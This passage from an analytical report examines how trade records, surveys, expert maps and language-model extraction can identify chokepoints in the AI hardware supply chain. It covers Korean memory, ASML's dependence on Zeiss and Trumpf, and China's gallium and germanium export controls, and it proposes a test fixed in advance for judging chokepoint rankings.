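Transaction records are most useful when an investigator already knows which goods and firms to look for, as with the aircraft parts that reached Russian airlines. Accelerators are hard to identify in the records, so an analyst usually has to start with a suspicious trade flow and then find out what explains it.

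SemiAnalysis found that China's memory exports to Hong Kong, a large trading hub, rose by 338 per cent in the year to April 2026, and suggested that this may reflect attempts to get around trade restrictions. But China's memory exports to all destinations rose by 236 per cent over the same period, so Hong Kong's share of them rose by about 30 per cent (4.38 / 3.36 = 1.30), a notable but much smaller increase. The records also don't show where the chips went next. They could have gone to a restricted buyer, to an ordinary electronics factory or back to mainland China.

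An unusual trade flow can have an innocent cause. Korea's chip exports to Malaysia nearly doubled in the first ten months of 2025, the fastest growth of any destination, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth*. In August 2026 Digitimes reported, citing SemiAnalysis, that HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan towards Malaysia. A program that screens for sudden growth would flag such growth as possible diversion. SemiAnalysis had linked the earlier growth to Intel's expansion of advanced packaging at a plant in Malaysia. Unlike the program, someone who knows the industry can quickly check that explanation.

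Missed cases are probably the bigger problem. China exported more than $20 billion of memory in April 2026, so a diverted consignment worth $20 million would be less than a thousandth of the monthly total, well within normal variation. Price rises can also hide a real change. China's memory imports from Korea were up 213 per cent in April 2026. Even if Korea had stopped sending HBM to China when the American control began, the total would still have risen because of higher prices for ordinary memory.

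Smugglers can also hide controlled goods in lawful trade, which makes the records wrong. Trade data can therefore give investigators leads, but not a reliable count of diverted accelerators. CNAS argues that the shortage makes smuggling a more urgent problem, and recommends stronger controls on HBM and checks on where chips are.

### Korean memory as a disruption chokepoint

For AI chips and memory, trade records are most helpful for finding disruption chokepoints, and the clearest one they point to is Korean memory. Korea's national code narrows the search, the shipments go to places where packaging happens, and buyers kept paying far more for roughly the same quantity. This buying pattern is evidence that replacement is slow, which trade records seldom provide. But the evidence covers memory in general, so an analyst still needs to ask manufacturers how much of the strain comes from HBM.

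The case for denial is weaker. The records can show which countries a ban on HBM would have to involve, but they omit the technical property the ban depends on. Ordinary trade records are close to useless for monitoring accelerators, because they group them with other computers and don't track them all the way to their users. The American tariff headings suggest a partial remedy. A government that wants to count accelerators can require importers to declare a chip's performance and intended use, though the performance limits would have to rise as chips improve.

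## Applying the method to lithography tools and specialty materials

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Korea has a customs code that narrows the search for it. The supply chain map gets worse further upstream. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and the rules O'Clery and colleagues use can't assign any inputs to a product with only one maker. Gallium and similar materials are cheap and many steps away from an accelerator, so they get very low scores when scoring is based on spending.

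### Why a product with one maker loses its inputs

By default, O'Clery and colleagues keep a link from product *i* to product *j* only if at least two firms both make *j* and buy *i*. Let *Sⱼ* be the set of firms that make *j*, and *Sᵢⱼ* the members of that set that also buy *i*. A subset can't be larger than the set it belongs to, so

|*Sᵢⱼ*| ≤ |*Sⱼ*|.

If only one firm makes *j*, then |*Sⱼ*| = 1, so *Sᵢⱼ* has at most one member for every possible input *i*, and the threshold deletes every link into *j*. Perfect records of ASML's purchases would not change this. If ASML were the only one of 10,000 firms to buy a certain mirror, the link would have a weight of 10,000, above the minimum weight of 2, but the threshold would still delete it because *Sᵢⱼ* would have only one member.

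Lowering the threshold to one firm doesn't solve the problem, because a maker must also sell more of *j* than the average seller. EUV scanners have only one seller, whose sales equal the average, so it doesn't count as a maker under a literal reading of the rule. *Sⱼ* is then empty, and the share of makers that buy *i* is zero divided by zero.

The same arithmetic affects markets with two or three sellers. Sellers can't all be above average, so a product needs at least three sellers for two to count as makers, and even three may not be enough. Akimitsu's figures for high-bandwidth memory imply market shares of about 57, 22 and 21 per cent. The average is 33 per cent, so only the largest firm would count as a maker. If this memory had its own product code and exports followed the same shares, it too would lose all its inputs.

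The method could recover some of these links, but only by counting one company several times. O'Clery and colleagues treat a company's branches in different countries as separate firms, and ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists factories in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. If at least three of these branches sold scanners abroad, two might be above average, and the method would then assign inputs to the scanner.

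The scanner can keep its outgoing link, to chips, if at least two chip-makers each spend more on scanners than the average buyer. If five chip-makers spend €8, €5, €3, €2 and €2 billion, the average is €4 billion and two of them qualify. If they instead spend €10, €3.5, €3, €2 and €1.5 billion, the average is the same but only one qualifies, so the scanner loses its link to chips as well.

None of this is visible in the published network, because its four-digit codes are too broad. EUV scanners share heading 8486 with older lithography machines, etchers, deposition tools and other chip-making equipment. Dozens of firms sell something under that heading, so it looks like a competitive market. It also passes the threshold and has plenty of inputs, but these are what toolmakers in general buy. Six-digit codes would not separate the scanners either, since 8486.20 covers most machines for making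 chips. An analyst who could obtain a code for EUV alone would see the monopoly but not its inputs. It is therefore safer to exclude products with fewer than about five sellers from the calculation and list their inputs by hand.

### Zeiss and Trumpf

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors rather than lenses to carry the pattern to the wafer. ASML buys about 80 per cent of its materials and parts from other companies, and many of those items have only one supplier. It reports that EUV parts are often so complex that a second supplier would be uneconomic.

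The optics are the clearest case. Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, is ASML's only supplier of mirrors, lenses, illuminators and other critical optical parts, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML states that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of lithography systems it can produce, and that if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a long time, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Companies tend to describe risks fully in annual reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, but they rarely describe the loss of a supplier in such strong terms.

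Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) names Trumpf and Zeiss as suppliers on which ASML depends significantly to increase production. This makes the laser a good candidate for a chokepoint, but the article is weaker evidence than ASML's statement about Zeiss because it doesn't establish how long another laser maker would need to replace Trumpf.

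Cross-border records would miss both of these links and catch several less important ones.

| Transaction | Customs declaration | What an analyst could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiss optics from Germany to the Netherlands | None, within the EU customs union | Nothing |
| Trumpf lasers from Germany to the Netherlands | None, for the same reason | Nothing |
| A scanner from the Netherlands to Taiwan | Yes, under 8486.20 | The buyer, and perhaps from the price that it is an EUV machine |
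| Spare parts from ASML to its Taiwanese branch | Yes, under 8486.90 | A flow between two ASML branches, without the factory that needs the parts |
| A repair visit or software upgrade in Taiwan | None | Nothing |

A map drawn from these records would start in the Netherlands, so an official using it to plan a denial policy would think of the Dutch government and overlook the German one. Yet CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) names Germany, because of Zeiss, among the allies that control a bottleneck in the AI supply chain. EU statistics offices do collect reports from larger firms on trade between member states, but they keep the individual entries confidential.

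The customs code for scanners is broad, but the declared value can identify ASML's most advanced machines because they cost far more than an etcher. The exporter may split one machine into several entries, though, because it travels in many crates. A customs entry can also come well before the matching sale in ASML's accounts, because ASML does some final testing at the customer's factory and books the revenue only after the customer accepts the machine.

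ASML used to ship its systems by air but has recently begun sending some by sea. A scanner bound for an American factory could therefore appear in public ship manifests, where earlier ones did not. Someone comparing two years of manifests might mistake this change for a rise in imports.

Even a complete record of scanner exports would not explain why those exports grow slowly. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 per cent in 2028, while customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need. If Zeiss can't make optics any faster, another ASML assembly hall would do little to raise output. The export figures would look the same whichever company was limiting production.

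### Machines bought once and used for decades

ASML estimates that about 95 per cent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. For goods like these, annual trade measures the wrong thing. Let *K* be the number of scanners in a factory at the end of a year, *I* the number it buys during the year and *R* the number it retires. Then

*Kₜ* = *Kₜ₋₁* + *Iₜ* − *Rₜ*.

Trade records contain imports, *I*, but the factory's output depends on its stock of scanners, *K*. Suppose a factory starts with 40 scanners, imports 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and none in the third, and retires none. Its imports double and then fall to zero, while its stock rises from 50 to 70 and stays there. The trade records show no scanner imports in the third year, although the factory relies on ASML more than in either earlier year.

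ASML's actual sales move almost as sharply. Customers in Taiwan accounted for 15.4 per cent of its sales in 2024 and 25.5 per cent in 2025, a rise from about €4.3 billion to €8.3 billion. Taiwan's chip-makers bought more because they were expanding, not because they had become twice as dependent on ASML. In 2024 China was ASML's largest market by far, with 36.1 per cent of sales, although export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. A link weighted by that year's spending would make China look more dependent on ASML than Taiwan was.

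Adding up many years of purchases gives a better estimate of the stock, since so few machines retire. However, GSCIP's data cover only 2021 to 2023, and ASML introduced its main EUV platform in 2013. A chip-maker that bought its scanners in 2019 and 2020 and then paused would not count as a buyer. Owners also resell machines they no longer need, so the first buyer's total includes scanners that have since moved to another country.

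Spare parts and servicing are a steadier guide, because a factory needs them for as long as its machines run. ASML (2025) reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €1,962 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 26 per cent of its sales. *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (trend, 2026) reports that upgrades of installed machines were growing surprisingly fast a year later. Some upgrades raise the number of wafers a machine can print in an hour, so a factory can increase its capacity without importing another scanner.

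Cutting off servicing as well as new machines would do damage sooner, because the machines a factory already has would deteriorate without parts and engineers. CNAS reports that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without servicing, but it doesn't give the most useful figure, an estimate of how long the machines would last. An analyst could partly fill this gap by tracking monthly exports of parts under code 8486.90, though that code covers parts for every kind of chip-making tool.

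### Gallium's many steps to a data centre

Gallium poses nearly the opposite problem. Official statistics on it go back many years, but the trade is worth very little. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet, estimates that the United States imported $15 million worth of the metal in 2025. A single advanced EUV scanner costs about 15 times as much.

Producers recover gallium as a by-product when they turn bauxite into alumina. One common route from gallium to AI hardware is through power supplies. A refiner purifies the metal, a chemical company turns it into a gallium compound, a chip-maker uses the compound to make gallium nitride power chips, and another firm builds those into a power supply. The power supply goes into a server, which goes to a cloud company. The cloud company is therefore six links from the first producer. Inomata and colleagues counted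 only up to five links in their study of chip-makers, so a search with the same limit would give the cloud company an exposure of exactly zero. With a higher limit, the score would be positive but tiny.

More gallium enters the United States in gallium arsenide wafers than as metal. Importers brought in 110,000 kilograms of these wafers in 2025, worth about $120 million. Gallium makes up roughly 48 per cent of gallium arsenide by weight, so the wafers contained about 53,000 kilograms of it, more than twice as much as the metal imports. Doped wafers share the six-digit code 3818.00 with the silicon wafers used for ordinary chips, so a search for gallium under its own name would miss them.

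Import shares by country are even more misleading. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, but from 2021 to 2024 it supplied only 18 per cent of American metal imports, behind Canada (28 per cent) and Japan (22) and ahead of Germany (16). An HHI based on those import shares is about 1,850, while Akimitsu's figure for production is 9,804. Schnebele lists no primary production in Canada, and Germany stopped in 2016. Much of what they sold was probably Chinese metal they had refined further, or gallium recovered from scrap.

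If firm-level records included the Canadian refiner's own purchases, an analyst could trace the metal one step further back, to China. Even an accurate table of direct imports would not show that link.

### China's export controls as a test

China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It suspended that ban for a year in November 2025, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports an extension from November 28, 2026 to January 27, 2027. A ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspended ban is separate from the 2023 licensing rules, so exporters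 presumably still need licences.

These two metals are among 14 minerals whose export to the United States China restricts, according to USGS's *Value of U.S. mineral production rose last year* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, describes a similar short extension for rare earths, which China announced shortly before an expected meeting between the two countries' presidents. Trade data can show how such controls affect shipments, but because the terms are so short, an analyst judging the risk of a cut-off also has to read the announcements.

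The 2024 ban is a useful test because it covered two metals at once, with different results for each. The germanium figures come from *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), another USGS data sheet.

| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world production | 99% | Largest producer; no reliable share |
| China's share of US metal imports, 2021–24 | 18% | 41% |
| US metal imports, 2024 | 11,000 kg | 21,000 kg |
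| US metal imports, 2025 (estimate) | 25,000 kg | 7,000 kg |
| Price per kg, 2024 to 2025 | $439 to $580 (US import value) | $1,991 to $4,100 (European price) |

American imports of gallium more than doubled in a year when the ban was in force for over ten months, while imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds. An analyst using production shares would have worried about gallium first and had no figure for germanium, since most producers don't publish their output. China's share of direct imports ranked the two metals correctly, even though it had looked misleading for gallium. Two metals are far too few to prefer one measure over the other, but the result is evidence against ranking minerals by production HHI alone.

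A likely reason is that the United States needs very little gallium. Its reported consumption was 19,000 kilograms in 2025, about 2 per cent of world production, and other countries could still buy gallium from China and resell it. Buyers may also have stocked up because they feared a longer ban. Imports exceeded reported consumption by 6,000 kilograms, but the surveyed consumers' stocks hardly changed, so traders or other buyers may hold the difference.

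Gallium lost to a ban on every country would be harder to replace, because plants outside China have a combined capacity of only about 120,000 kilograms a year, most of it idle, and China produced 900,000. Gallium is therefore a serious disruption chokepoint for the world but, on this evidence, a leaky denial chokepoint against one small buyer, even though its HHI is the same in both cases.

### What the germanium shortage disrupted

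Germanium also ran short outside the United States. In the first nine months of the year, China exported 36,656 kilograms of the metal in 2023, 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025. Belgium and Germany, which had together supplied half of America's imports of the metal, each received only about 2,000 kilograms from China in that period of 2025. Third countries had much less to pass on, and by October the European price had reached $5,380 a kilogram.

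The ban probably did little damage to AI hardware. Data centres need germanium mainly for optical fibre, which is made with germanium dioxide and tetrachloride. American imports of the dioxide rose from 11,000 to 17,000 kilograms in 2025, though Tolcin attributes the rise to purchases ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods rather than to the ban. Germanium metal did become scarce, but it goes into infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites and radiation detectors. Combined imports of metal and dioxide fell by a quarter. Neither Schnebele nor Tolcin reports that any maker of AI hardware stopped production.

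Recycling and substitutes eased the shortage somewhat. Lens makers routinely recover the germanium they machine away, and a type of glass can replace germanium in some infrared equipment. Tolcin gives no reliable estimate of how much recycled germanium reached the market, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage it covered.

Anyone following monthly customs data could have seen supply tighten before China banned sales to the United States, because China's exports had already halved. If buyers rushed to stock up before licensing began in August 2023, the drop looks larger than it was. The licensing rules were also public, so the figures mostly confirmed that China was using them.

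A product network would have missed even this, because unwrought gallium and unwrought germanium share the six-digit code 8112.92. Leaving aside the other metals in that code, and small amounts of germanium that have another code, American imports under it weighed 32,000 kilograms in both 2024 (11,000 of gallium and 21,000 of germanium) and 2025 (25,000 of gallium and 7,000 of germanium). The total did not change even though germanium had become scarce and gallium plentiful. America's ten-digit codes separate the two metals, but they group germanium tetrachloride, the form closest to AI use, with other "unspecified chlorides", and Tolcin has no import figure for it.

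### Photoresist and indium phosphide

Manufactured materials are usually harder to trace than metals. Photoresist, which comes largely from a few Japanese companies, is used to make accelerator chips at both the processor plants in Taiwan and the memory plants in South Korea. None of it remains in the finished chip, so examining an accelerator would not reveal the dependence.

Photoresist falls under six-digit code 3707.90, for chemicals with photographic uses, which also covers toner for office copiers. Including toner affects the trade totals and also lowers the weight of the link to chips. Suppose 60 per cent of chip-makers buy something under this code. If only 0.5 per cent of all firms do, the link has a weight of 120. If toner buyers raise that share to 5 per cent, the weight drops to 12, even though chip-makers need photoresist as much as before.

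Six-digit trade codes group EUV photoresist with other products, including toner, so no trade figure at that level gives its value alone. Price per kilogram can help distinguish advanced resists from toner, which costs far less, but it won't separate a resist for the finest layers from one for older chips. Only the factory and its suppliers know how many months of trials a replacement would take, so an analyst generally has to ask them.

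Indium phosphide is easier to assess at the stage where indium is refined. Makers of optical links use the compound in lasers and light detectors, and USGS's *Indium* (2026) projects that AI will increase demand for it. According to the USGS, China refined about 760 tonnes of indium in 2025, South Korea 180 and Japan 65, with smaller amounts refined in Canada, France, Belgium and Russia. That gives an HHI of about 5,200, which is high but well below gallium's.

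The USGS also lists refining capacity, which may be more useful. Refineries outside China could have produced about 255 tonnes more than they did, roughly a third of China's output. If China stopped exporting indium, the rest of the world could replace some of it quickly, provided the refineries could get enough raw material. This is a rare case in which public data help estimate how fast buyers could switch, but the data cover only the metal. Turning indium into flawless indium phosphide wafers is a separate, more specialised business, and spare refining capacity doesn't help if the wafer plants are the bottleneck.

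### Refineries rather than mines

The method works best for bulk minerals. Copper and cobalt have their own codes, and a kilogram of refined copper is much the same product wherever it comes from, so weight is a meaningful measure of quantity, which it never is for chips. Copper ore and refined copper also have different four-digit headings, as do cobalt ore and cobalt metal, so even O'Clery and colleagues' network can treat mining and refining as different products.

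Akimitsu calculates an HHI from countries' shares of each mineral in the ground, at the mine and at the refinery. Separating these stages matters because concentration tends to be highest in refining.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

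The index rises at every step. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, much of it from Congolese mines. The refining figures come from several sources and mostly describe 2024, while the mining figures are for 2025, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps are too large to be explained this way. A government that relied only on geological surveys would send its diplomats to the wrong countries. It would avoid this mistake by using trade records that follow ore from the mine to the refinery.

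Akimitsu concludes that such concentration is man-made, so industrial policy can change it. Gallium partly supports this. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government has granted $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce primary gallium and, by Akimitsu's account, stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. China now has about 700,000 kilograms of unused annual capacity, nearly 40 times annual US consumption. It could easily lower the price again, and the new plants might then survive only with subsidies or guaranteed buyers.

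## Filling the gaps and testing the map

Customs records don't show Zeiss's sales to ASML, substrates sold within Taiwan or rented accelerators. Researchers can look for these links in other sources, but each source has its own biases and other drawbacks. Adding links doesn't guarantee a better ranking, so researchers still need to test the map after adding them.

### Compulsory surveys

A government can require companies to name their suppliers. In the United States, this falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Defense Production Act of 1950 required organisations that design, produce or distribute chips in the country to take part in its survey of the industry. The bureau still uses this power. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the bureau would survey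 about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing.

These surveys take firms fairly little time, but the reports are slow. In a 2025 statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the bureau estimates that a firm needs about 11 hours to answer a survey and that a final report typically takes 12 to 18 months. If officials had ordered a survey at the first signs of the memory shortage in the third quarter of 2025, on that schedule they would get the report between late 2026 and early 2027.

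A survey can produce information that no trade record contains. In January 2024 the bureau began asking companies about older types of chip made in China, and it published the results in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* (2024). In one part of the survey, 22 chip suppliers said that no other foundry was available for 31 per cent of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them. For another 41 per cent, they already used other foundries as well. These answers are direct evidence on substitutability, though the other foundries may not have had capacity to spare.

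But companies can't report what they don't know. The bureau also surveyed 97 companies that put chips into their products, with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and 44 per cent of them couldn't determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. The bureau estimated that such chips made up 2.8 per cent of the total by number. Three large companies accounted for 80 per cent of that estimated use, so a mistake by one of them could change the national figure considerably.

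Jurisdiction also limits the bureau, which can ask Micron about its gas suppliers but probably can't compel a photoresist maker in Japan to name its suppliers. The bureau is continuing its assessment with a focus on materials and equipment, which should help because trade records are weakest there. Companies in the first round were already worried about bare wafers, wet chemicals and gases such as helium and neon, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Boosting the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

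### Expert maps and teardowns

Engineers can also draw the map from their knowledge of how chips are made. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes such a map for advanced chips, which links materials, tools and production steps to the countries and companies that provide them. This kind of map still shows the inputs to an EUV scanner even though only one firm makes the scanner, and it still includes a gas however little the gas costs. Building the map takes specialists' time, as does updating it whenever the industry changes.

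Specialists are most likely to miss little-known suppliers. One way to estimate how many critical inputs they miss is to have two groups draw up lists separately. Suppose each group names 40 critical inputs and 30 are on both lists. The second group found 30 of the first group's 40, or three-quarters. If it found the same share of all critical inputs, there are 40 / 0.75 ≈ 53 of them. The two lists together have 50, so about three are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because experts read the same reports and tend to overlook the same things.

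A teardown, in which a laboratory opens a device and identifies its parts, doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But it covers only what is in the device, so it misses manufacturing materials and equipment such as photoresist and scanners. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, even a company that identified the designer of every chip in its product often wouldn't know who fabricated them, because there is frequently no visible sign of the factory. Specialist laboratories do better with advanced chips. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights opened a new Huawei phone and found a processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. One device is still a small sample, because an accelerator with SK hynix memory may be followed off the same line by one with Samsung memory.

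### Statistical reconstruction

Where only totals are available, researchers can estimate who trades with whom. Fessina and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. The most accurate one uses each firm's total sales, its purchases from each industry and the number of links in each industry. The expected sale from supplier *i* to customer *j* is

*E*(*wᵢⱼ*) = *sᵢ* × *bⱼ* / *W*,

where *sᵢ* is the supplier's total sales, *bⱼ* is what the customer buys from the supplier's industry, and *W* is that industry's total sales. The researchers tested the method on Ecuador's real network of firms. It found seven of the ten firms with the highest economic systemic risk index, and nine of the top 15. A version that knew only each firm's total purchases and the average flows between industries did as well at finding these firms but overstated their risk. These are impressive results for methods that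 don't know which firms actually traded.

Methods that spread purchases over an industry in proportion to suppliers' size are less promising for finding chokepoints, because they make a sole supplier look replaceable. Suppose an optics industry sells $10 billion a year, and one firm sells $3 billion of mirrors, all to a single scanner maker that buys no other optics. The formula multiplies the firm's sales by the scanner maker's purchases and divides by the industry's total sales, which gives an expected sale of 3 × 3 / 10 = $0.9 billion. The scanner maker then appears to get 30 per cent of its optics from its only real supplier and 70 per cent from firms whose products wouldn't work.

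Ialongo and colleagues say they care more about finding the range of networks that would behave like the real one than about finding the true links. That is sensible for estimating how badly a whole economy would suffer, but an official can't base an export ban on a supply link that only probably exists.

### Public documents read by a language model

Cen and colleagues published their map of the AI industry in November 2026. They started from 36 developers of AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Huawei. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for the developers' names together with words such as "partnership" or "investment". They ran a language model over each page twice to extract relationships, with their type, direction and supporting evidence. The map covers over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of the analysis, the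 researchers dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520.

| Measure | What it rewards | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | Many reported relationships | Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft |
| Betweenness | Lying on shortest paths | Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft |
| PageRank | Links from organisations that score highly themselves | OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google |
| Reach in two steps | Many direct and indirect customers | NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft |
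| SpringRank | Being far upstream | TSMC, Groq, Crusoe |
| Links to other clusters, compute only | Connecting separate groups | NVIDIA, AMD, then Microsoft and Google |

SpringRank treats each link as a spring that pulls a supplier one step above its customer, then finds the positions that stretch the springs least. Of these measures, only SpringRank puts TSMC first, which suggests that the direction of links matters a lot in a supply chain.

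Cen and colleagues used the last measure to find chokepoints. They divided the network into clusters of closely connected organisations, then counted each organisation's neighbours in other clusters. NVIDIA has 165 such neighbours through compute relationships, AMD has 48 and TSMC has 27. Meta, which mostly buys accelerators, has 26. Chip factories could keep running without Meta, but hardly any advanced accelerators would be made without TSMC, so the measure seems to reflect how many partners an organisation has more than how hard it is to replace. ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory aren't in the top ten.

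The main reason is probably how the researchers searched. An article about Zeiss and ASML gets into the data only if it turns up in a search for one of the 36 developers, so coverage thins with each step towards the chip suppliers. ASML does appear among the close relationships they pick out, but as an investor that took a stake of about 11 per cent in Mistral, one of the 36. The search method also explains part of NVIDIA's lead over AMD, since NVIDIA was a starting point and AMD wasn't. All the searches were in English, from a San Francisco location, and couldn't get past paywalls.

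The concentration figures also need careful reading, because they measure shares of reported relationships, not of sales. The HHI for compute and hardware is 540 on the 10,000-point scale, about what 18 firms with equal shares would produce. That is the highest of any part of the network, but far below the 4,174 that Akimitsu calculates for high-bandwidth memory. Two of the three measures that Cen and colleagues use support their conclusion that concentration is rising, but the third, 1/HHI, rose, which means that links became more evenly spread.

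Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found one with the wrong status and couldn't fully check the other four. Recorded links are therefore mostly right, but the check doesn't show how many are missing. To find out, someone could count how many of the suppliers named in NVIDIA's annual filing are in the data.

Still, the data are public and regularly updated, and they cover deals that don't appear in customs records, such as a $10 billion cloud contract between Google and Meta. They are a better starting point for monitoring chokepoints among cloud companies than in lithography.

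### A European matrix of risks

A European project uses language models on documents from further upstream. ALLPROS, an alliance of chip companies, EU governments and the European Commission, keeps a "chance-and-risk matrix" to decide which problems need joint action. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried to fill it automatically. They used GPT-4o to extract 76,207 risks and opportunities from annual reports and similar documents for Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, the gas supplier Air Liquide and the wafer maker Siltronic. A second language model judged 76 per cent of a sample of 500 to be fully valid, and 92.6 per cent to be at least partly valid.

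These items are harder to use in a map than the relationships Cen and colleagues recorded, because they describe a company's risks and need not name the supplier behind them. The ranking also depends on weights that Salkić and colleagues chose with experts. Each item's score is the product of a weight for its category, a weight for how recent it is, and a factor for its links to past events. Geopolitical items get a category weight of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for a category of medium importance, which partly explains why Salkić and colleagues find that trade restrictions are the dominant risk for all five companies.

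The researchers compared the system's ranking with an expert's. The expert ranked ten risks for each company, and the average rank correlation was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With ten items, correlations below about 0.65 can easily arise by chance, and only Infineon's, at 0.97, exceeds that. Four of the six researchers work at Infineon, so the weights may suit that company best. The expert also chose from the system's own top 100, with its scores in view, and so couldn't reveal any risk the system had missed. Coverage also depends on language. The system kept 23,594 items for Intel but only 3,787 for Air Liquide, which publishes mainly in French.

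### Secret supply

Some links are missing because someone wants them hidden, as with defence purchases, though even the seller may not know the full chain of suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that companies could name the foundry for only 23 per cent of defence products known or expected to contain chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Many of the companies had bought through distributors.

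Chipmaking for China is often harder to see, because firms that break or stretch export controls have reason to hide it. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI accelerator. TSMC's own records would have shown a sale to another customer, so even a complete copy of them would not have linked the chip to Huawei.

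Governments hold further data that outsiders can't use, such as the British transaction records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's recent surveys include a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", but the bureau must keep survey answers confidential and publishes them only in aggregate. A government could still help by checking an outside map against its own data and publishing only the share of known links that the map contains.

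### How hidden links reverse a ranking

Suppose a toolmaker supplies ten chip factories, a packaging firm supplies six, and an analyst ranks them by how many factories they supply.

| | Toolmaker | Packaging firm |
|---|---|---|
| True links | 10 | 6 |
| Half of all links missing at random (average) | 5 | 3 |
| Eight of the toolmaker's links hidden | 2 | 6 |

If misspelt names or lost files remove each link with a probability of one half, the toolmaker still comes first 77 per cent of the time, ties 12 per cent of the time and comes second 11 per cent of the time. More records would reduce this error. But if eight of the toolmaker's customers have their names withheld because they consider its machines so important, and all the packaging firm's links remain visible, the packaging firm comes first every time. The same happens whenever more than 40 per cent of the toolmaker's links are hidden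 and none of the packaging firm's are.

Adding another year of the same records would repeat the mistake, and a program trained on them would underestimate how many customers toolmakers have. A better remedy is to compare recorded sales with the revenue a company reports. If the toolmaker reports $1 billion and the records contain $200 million, coverage is 20 per cent, and dividing the two visible links by 0.2 gives the true number, ten. This works only if the hidden customers are about as large as the visible ones. Where revenue is secret too, the analyst can at least report how many hidden links would change the ranking. In this example the number is five, and a maker of sensitive equipment could plausibly have that many hidden links.

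### A test fixed in advance

None of these sources comes with proof that a map built from it finds real chokepoints. Researchers could test one as follows.

1. **Choose the kind of chokepoint and a cut-off date.** For disruption and the British data, the date could be the end of 2023, when the records stop.
2. **Ask specialists for a list of critical inputs** before they see any scores.
3. **List the supply interruptions after the cut-off by a fixed rule**, such as every export ban, factory fire or bankruptcy that a particular trade newspaper reported. The list must include interruptions that did no harm, since otherwise there are no false alarms to count. China's mineral controls and the Nexperia dispute would both be on it.
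4. **Compute the scores from the data as they stood at the cut-off.** Journalists often name an obscure supplier only after it has failed, so a later version of the data would contain part of the answer.
5. **Rank the same products by HHI** and flag equally many from each ranking.

HHI is a good baseline because it needs only market shares. If a network score doesn't outperform it, there is little reason to collect a billion transactions.

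Suppose specialists name ten of 200 products as critical. Picking 20 products at random would find one of the ten on average. The network's top 20 includes four of them, and the HHI's top 20 includes seven. The two lists share eight products, and only one of the network's four is missing from the HHI's list. Using both lists therefore finds one more critical input than the HHI list alone, but it means investigating 12 more products. Investigating the next 12 products by HHI instead might also have found that input.

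This comparison favours the HHI if specialists tend to think of famous monopolies, so the test also needs real events. Suppose 20 interruptions happened after the cut-off, and eight of them stopped production.

| Ranking | Hits | Missed stoppages | False alarms | Harmless and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network score | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| HHI | 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The HHI was right 15 times and the network score 11 times. Suppose they disagreed about eight interruptions, with the HHI right about six and the network score about two. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 29 per cent, so the result is weak evidence. With three times as many events and the same proportions, that chance would drop to about 2 per cent. The events also have to be separate, so an earthquake that cuts off five inputs should count once.

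The test needs to change for other kinds of chokepoint. To test chokepoints for denial, researchers would use past export bans as the events, and a hit would be a flagged product that the target could not get elsewhere. To test chokepoints for monitoring, they could take accelerators whose users they already know and count how many the records trace to the right user.

### What a revenue forecast can show

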